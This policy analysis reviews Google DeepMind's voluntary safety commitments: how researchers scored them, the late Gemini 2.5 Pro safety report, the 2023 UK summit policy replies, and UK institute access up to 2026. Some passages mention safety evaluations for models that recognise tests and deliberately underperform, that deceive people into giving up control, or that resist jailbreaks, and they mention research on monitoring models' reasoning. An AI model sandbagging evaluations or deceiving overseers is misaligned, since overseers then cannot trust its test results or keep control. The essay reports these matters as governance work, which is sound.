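| Marking AI content | 4 of 4 | |
| Public reporting | 6 of 7 | Described external adversarial tests without giving the results |
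| Research on societal risks | 4 of 4 | |
| Society's challenges | 2 of 3 | No programme found to help citizens understand AI |

A company failed an indicator when the researchers could not find enough public evidence, even if it was keeping the promise in private. Only the sixth commitment required companies to publish anything. Google may well have had an insider-threat programme for Gemini and seen good reason not to describe it. But at least one company earned each of the three points for weight security, so some disclosure was possible. Wang and colleagues quoted "prioritizing cybersecurity safeguards" from Google's own progress report as an example of a high-level claim without proof.

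The scoring seems too strict in places. The fourth commitment lets a company either create a bounty or add AI to an existing one. Google did the latter and still lost a point. It also received no credit for sharing information with government, although it had given earlier Gemini models to the UK's AI Safety Institute for evaluation.

Elsewhere the scoring is generous, because the indicators are yes-or-no and a thin effort can earn the same point as a thorough one. Google's bug bounty earned a full point despite its exclusions, and a short section at the end of the Gemini technical report earned the point on limitations.

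The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores, averaging 74.4% against 40.7% for the other companies. Membership itself helped with two indicators, one on sharing information with companies and one on having a forum that shares information about risks, but together these are worth less than seven percentage points, a small part of the gap. The members include some of the largest AI developers, which probably had more staff to do the work and document it. The figures do not show that joining the Forum improved any company's conduct.

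### The missing Gemini 2.5 Pro report

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025, after the period Wang and colleagues examined. The company called the model its most capable yet and said it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", but published no safety report with it. Nolan and Kahn (2025) argued in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that the omission broke the White House commitment on public reporting and similar promises Google had made under a G7 code of conduct and at the 2024 Seoul AI summit.

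The scope clause gave Google little basis for arguing that the commitments did not cover the model. Transformer pointed out that Google's announcement described the model as "state-of-the-art on a wide range of benchmarks", which placed it above the frontier on either reading of "current".

On 2 April a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune that the model had been tested before its release and that a report was "forthcoming". A six-page model card followed on 16 April, about three weeks after the launch. Google called any suggestion that it had reneged on its commitments "inaccurate", according to Kahn and Nolan's *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (2025). It treated the March version as a preview. According to Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), the company would publish a detailed technical report once per model family, after the series became generally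 available, and separate reports on dangerous capabilities at regular intervals.

Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the card "meager". It lacked key results, such as those from red-teaming. He said Google may either have released the model before it finished testing or have a new policy of withholding the results until every user had access. He also worried that one report per model family would miss versions adapted for purposes such as coding or cybersecurity, which can behave very differently from the original.

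The longer report, Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025), appeared in late June after a three-month delay. In August, British parliamentarians accused Google of a "breach of trust" over the delay, Fortune (2025) reported.

Google's defence has some basis in the text of the commitment, which sets no deadline and does not mention previews. The defence is much weaker when judged against the commitment's purpose, which is for people to understand the capabilities and limitations of the systems they use. People were using Gemini 2.5 Pro from March, and Google was offering it widely to American college students by mid-April. For the first three weeks, users had only Google's assurance that it had tested the model.

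### Reporting on the newest models

Google has since reported more quickly and in more detail. In November 2025, it published a separate risk report for Gemini 3 Pro that covered weapons, cyberattacks, AI research and manipulation, and included an exploratory look at misalignment.

In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced the general release of Google's latest flagship on 13 October 2026. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* gives the same date for its model card. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is more than 90 pages long, compared with six for the first Gemini 2.5 Pro card. It covers independent external testing for weapons risks, cyberattacks and manipulation, and whether the model recognises tests and deliberately underperforms in them. It also examines resistance to jailbreaks and the risk of losing control of the model.

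Google DeepMind's list of model cards does not include one for Gemini 2.0 Pro because, according to a footnote, the company released it only as an experimental model. Google can therefore still release a model without a card by calling it experimental.

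## Preparing for the UK AI Safety Summit

On 24 May 2023, before the quarter began, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the chief executives of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They discussed risks ranging from disinformation to existential threats, and voluntary safety measures that the laboratories were considering, according to the joint statement in the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023). The executives agreed to work closely with the Foundation Model Taskforce, a government team with £100 million in initial funding. The government later renamed the team the Frontier AI Taskforce, turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025.

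### The promise of access to models

Sunak (2023) announced in *PM London Tech Week speech* on 12 June that the three laboratories had committed to give "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety purposes. The access was meant to help build better evaluations and help the government learn what the systems could do. The government was also trying to attract these companies. In the same speech, Sunak celebrated Google's decision to put its whole AI division under a British chief executive and promised to make the UK the best country in the world for technology businesses.

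The promise was vague about timing. "Early access" suggests access before release, but "priority access" could mean only that British officials would get the model before other outsiders, possibly after the public already had it. A week later, The Next Web's *UK's 'early access' to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) pointed out that it was also unclear what the companies would share. It warned that they could shape the UK's approach to safety around their own technologies, because the country had no legal framework for AI.

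British officials and AI developers were still negotiating in late September. The officials wanted to examine the internal workings of large language models, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Bloomberg Law's *UK Seeks Greater Access to AI Companies' Technology* (2023). The developers feared exposing trade secrets or becoming targets for cyberattacks, and no law required them to grant access.

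The talks covered model weights, among other things. An Anthropic spokesperson said in Information Age's *UK government calls for AI infrastructure access ahead of global summit* that sharing weights would have "significant security implications". The spokesperson said the company was exploring access through an API, which lets outsiders test a model without its weights. A person close to the talks said the companies had reasonable concerns and were not being obstructive.

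In October, Google DeepMind said it was giving selected researchers structured access to one of its leading models and was working with the Taskforce on this. It did not name the model or say whether the public could already use it.

### The September request

On 4 September the UK government published five objectives for the summit, which it would hold at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November:

- a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI and the need for action
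- a process for international collaboration on safety
- appropriate safety measures for individual organisations
- possible joint research, including on evaluations and new standards
- examples of how safe AI could do good around the world.

Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief operating officer, publicly called for an international approach to AI that month. The third objective affected the laboratory most directly. In September the Technology Secretary, Michelle Donelan, asked leading AI companies to set out their safety policies, and they published their replies on 27 October. Although it appeared after the quarter ended, Google DeepMind's reply is the fullest record of what the laboratory was doing at the time.

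The UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* names Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. Inflection joined the list later.

Google DeepMind (2023) wrote that Donelan had asked about seven areas, whereas the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) lists nine. The laboratory covered all nine under eight headings, combining vulnerability reporting with monitoring for misuse, and added a section on AI for good. Neither side explained the number seven, but Donelan's letter may have grouped the topics differently from the government's later list.

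### What was in place and what was not

The reply covered both established practices and plans for future models.

| Area | In place in October 2023 | In preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Risk review | Ethics and safety assessments, updated as a model develops | A framework for frontier models, from before training until after release |
| Evaluations | Content safety, fairness and inclusion | Biosecurity, cybersecurity, persuasion and manipulation, autonomous replication and adaptation |
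| Security | Round-the-clock monitoring and a team for insider threats, both across Google | Stronger protection for the weights of models open to serious misuse |
| Problems after release | User feedback, rewards for reported flaws, monitoring of news and social media | A process for AI companies to tell each other about dangerous capabilities |
| Training data | Review of origin, content and licence before researchers use the data | |

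Google DeepMind gave several reasons why tests for dangerous capabilities are hard to build. Some would require work in a biological laboratory or with customers using a live model, which raises practical and legal problems. Someone also has to decide how well a model must do to count as safe enough, which the company called a normative decision that "needs to be taken in a legitimate way". This suggests that it did not think developers should decide this alone. Separate internal teams checked models with held-out evaluations, which developers do not use to improve a model. This makes it harder to train a model simply to pass.

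The process for developers to warn one another about potentially dangerous capabilities was at an early stage and had not yet been agreed. Google DeepMind said that some members of the Frontier Model Forum had already discovered capabilities "in an area of security concern", along with ways to reduce the risk, and were considering how to use that research as a case study for the process. It did not identify the companies or the area.

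The security section gave much more detail about Google as a whole than about frontier models. For example, Google had a dedicated team for insider threats, but Google DeepMind didn't describe which employees could access the weights of its most advanced models or how it controlled that access.

### The draft risk categories

The reply described a scheme, still under consideration, for sorting models into categories by potential risk, with recommended safeguards for each. Low-risk models would continue under the existing process. For riskier models, the safeguards might include strict information security, internal review before anyone extended the model's abilities, disclosures to appropriate outsiders, and records of where the model and its derivatives were in use, so that the laboratory could withdraw them.

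Before training, staff would predict how well the new model would perform and compare it with similar models that had already been through the process. They would then choose a category, allowing some margin for error. For example, if they expected a new model to be slightly better at biology than its predecessor, they might put it in the same category, or in a stricter one if the forecast was uncertain.

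During training, staff would check that the model was not performing much better than predicted. Models in some categories might already need safeguards at this stage.

After training, the safeguards for the original category would apply automatically. A team that wanted to relax them could submit the model to an expert committee, which could change the category after considering evaluations, red-teaming results and guidelines for the relevant type of risk.

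The scheme's main strength is that the safeguards stay in place unless somebody makes a case for removing them, so a product team could not avoid them by leaving the tests unfinished. But the first category depends on a forecast, and Google DeepMind acknowledged elsewhere in its reply that models can develop abilities nobody predicted. Monitoring during training is supposed to catch these, but it did not specify what staff would do if a model greatly exceeded its forecast. It also did not say how many categories there would be or whether anyone from outside the company would sit on the committee.

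The government had asked companies to adopt what it called responsible capability scaling, under which a company would state in advance which risks it would monitor, whom it would notify, and at what level of dangerous capability it would slow down or pause. Google DeepMind named the risks it was working on but did not specify a capability level at which it would pause.

In May 2024 the laboratory published its Frontier Safety Framework, which Google DeepMind (2024) described in a summary of its safety research as broadly following responsible capability scaling. It is organised around critical capability levels, the points at which a model could cause severe harm without additional safeguards. The framework is more specific than the draft because it describes abilities that evaluators can test for, but it is also somewhat less cautious. The draft kept safeguards in place until a committee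 relaxed them, whereas the framework requires a stronger response when there is evidence that a model is approaching a critical level.

The second version, in February 2025, dealt with models that might deceive people into giving up control, according to Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025). The third added a formal threshold, called a critical capability level, for harmful manipulation, according to Digital Watch's *Google DeepMind updates AI safety framework for advanced risks*. Manipulation had been one of the laboratory's four priorities for new evaluations in October 2023. Google still used the framework in October 2026 to assess Gemini 4 Argon.

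### How outsiders graded the replies

On the day the companies published their replies, the government released a list of 42 good practices in its nine areas. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues used the list to grade six companies before the summit. Their group of 15 included academics, experts on AI regulation and technical researchers. They gave a company two points for clearly meeting a practice, one for possibly meeting it and none for not meeting it. At least two people checked each score.

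Google DeepMind scored 75%, level with Microsoft and just ahead of OpenAI at 74%. Anthropic came first with 82%, while Amazon got 58% and Meta 48%. The gap between Google DeepMind and OpenAI was about one point out of 84, which means very little.

Google DeepMind lost most of its points on responsible capability scaling because it had not yet published a policy, which only Anthropic had done. The graders praised its rule that researchers must apply to a dedicated data team before using data to train a model. No company met the practice of inviting outsiders to assess its training data, or of preparing to withdraw a model quickly in the worst case. Google DeepMind was considering measures for withdrawing models, but only as part of its draft scheme.

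This was a rapid review of what companies had written, so a high score does not show that a company did what it described. The scores may also be somewhat unfair, since the companies probably replied without seeing the final list. All six companies met the practice of conducting research to advance AI safety, which the graders took as a sign that the government had worded it too broadly.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wanted an indefinite pause in progress towards artificial general intelligence, was harsher. In MIRI's *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023), Nate Soares judged all the policies inadequate and dismissed Google DeepMind's as "low-content corporate platitudes". Matthew Gray, who had read the replies more closely, disagreed about Google DeepMind, pointing out that it explicitly considered a user getting help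 with a bioweapon, whereas Microsoft never mentioned biological or catastrophic risks. This persuaded Soares to rank Google DeepMind slightly above Microsoft, though Soares and Gray both still placed it well below Anthropic and OpenAI.

Gray did find one passage evasive. In its section on monitoring for misuse, Google DeepMind described tracking the use of AlphaFold but reported only the benefits to researchers, without discussing whether anyone was using the system to look for harmful proteins. The criticism is fair, because the government had asked how the company would detect misuse. Gray also thought written policies gave outsiders little to judge, and that a company's track record would be more informative.

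### Complaints of exclusion

Shortly before the summit, trade unions and campaign groups complained in an open letter to Sunak that the event marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI. They objected to the summit's focus on frontier models and to the influence of the companies that build them.

The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), a summary of its consultations, reports 24 preparatory events involving hundreds of people and organisations. Ministers attended most of them. Participants raised bias, job losses and disinformation, and some worried that complex regulation would favour large technology companies. Matt Clifford, the Prime Minister's representative for the summit, later told a Commons committee that, in his view, unacceptable bias in an AI system was a safety risk, according to a UK Parliament transcript.

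The consultation was broad, but it did not give everyone equal influence. The government acknowledged that places at the summit were limited. The heads of three laboratories had met the Prime Minister in May, and their companies were negotiating directly with officials over access. Most civil society groups could only comment on an agenda the government had already set.

### What became of the access promise

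At Bletchley, Sunak announced that governments and leading AI companies would work together to test the safety of new models before release. The arrangement was voluntary, and the new AI Safety Institute would do the UK's share of the testing.

Google DeepMind at first appeared to do better than its competitors. In 2024 the Center for AI Safety's newsletter cited a Politico report that only Google DeepMind had given the institute access to a model before release, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not.

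Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. On 29 August, 60 British parliamentarians from several parties protested in an open letter to Hassabis, calling on Google to clarify its commitment to safety testing and transparency. The campaign group PauseAI UK (2025) organised and published the letter, whose signatories included the former Defence Secretary Des Browne and Baroness Kidron, a campaigner for digital rights.

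The parliamentarians' letter is based mainly on the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which Google signed at the Seoul summit in May 2024, rather than on the promise of June 2023. According to Fortune, companies promised in Seoul to "publicly report" their models' capabilities and risk assessments. This gave the parliamentarians a signed text to cite, whereas the public learned of the 2023 promise from a sentence in Sunak's speech, which set no deadline and did not define access.

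A Google DeepMind spokesperson told TIME that the company had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the UK institute and with outside experts, including the testing firms Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. But Google also said the institute received the model only after its release. Sharing it then might count as "priority access", but it does not match what Sunak announced at Bletchley. If the institute had found a serious problem, people would already have been using the model.

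### The arrangement in 2026

The current arrangement dates from December 2025. Under the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025), the laboratory gives the institute "priority technical access to its frontier models" and exchanges information with it about their capabilities and emerging security risks. Hassabis and the Technology Secretary, Liz Kendall, signed it for 36 months, so it should run until late 2028. It is voluntary and not legally binding.

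The memorandum stays close to the 2023 wording but omits "early". It sets no deadline for access and does not require testing before release, so Google DeepMind could handle another model as it handled Gemini 2.5 Pro without clearly breaching the text. Google DeepMind's *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) states that the laboratory has worked with the institute since November 2023 to test its most capable models. It does not specify when the tests took place, so it is compatible with Google's account of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

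The two organisations also agreed to do research together. The UK AI Security Institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* lists two initial subjects: monitoring the written reasoning that models produce before they answer, and AI's effects on economic activity. Isaac and Larter add a third, AI's social and emotional effects. The institute may learn more from shared data and ideas than from testing finished models. But Fortune (2025) noted that the partnership could raise doubts about the institute's objectivity when it tests Google DeepMind's models.

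The government also has a commercial interest in the relationship. Under the same memorandum, Google DeepMind and Google Cloud will explore a version of Gemini for government departments, and Google DeepMind will try to develop one based on England's national curriculum. Although participation is not supposed to help or harm Google when it competes for public contracts, the department responsible for the institute now has reasons to want Gemini to succeed.

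Events in September 2026 exposed another weakness of voluntary access. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reported that Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5.1 to selected American organisations without submitting it to the UK institute, the first time it had bypassed the British testers. Later that month the White House reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from the institute until American authorities had tested them. According to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, a senior US official justified the request by saying "they're American companies".

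The same reasoning could apply to Google DeepMind. It is based in London, but the company named in the memorandum is Google LLC of Mountain View, California. Google was already voluntarily giving the US government early access to Gemini 4 Argon, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*. If the US government asked Google to make British testers wait, the memorandum would give the UK no legal way to insist on access.
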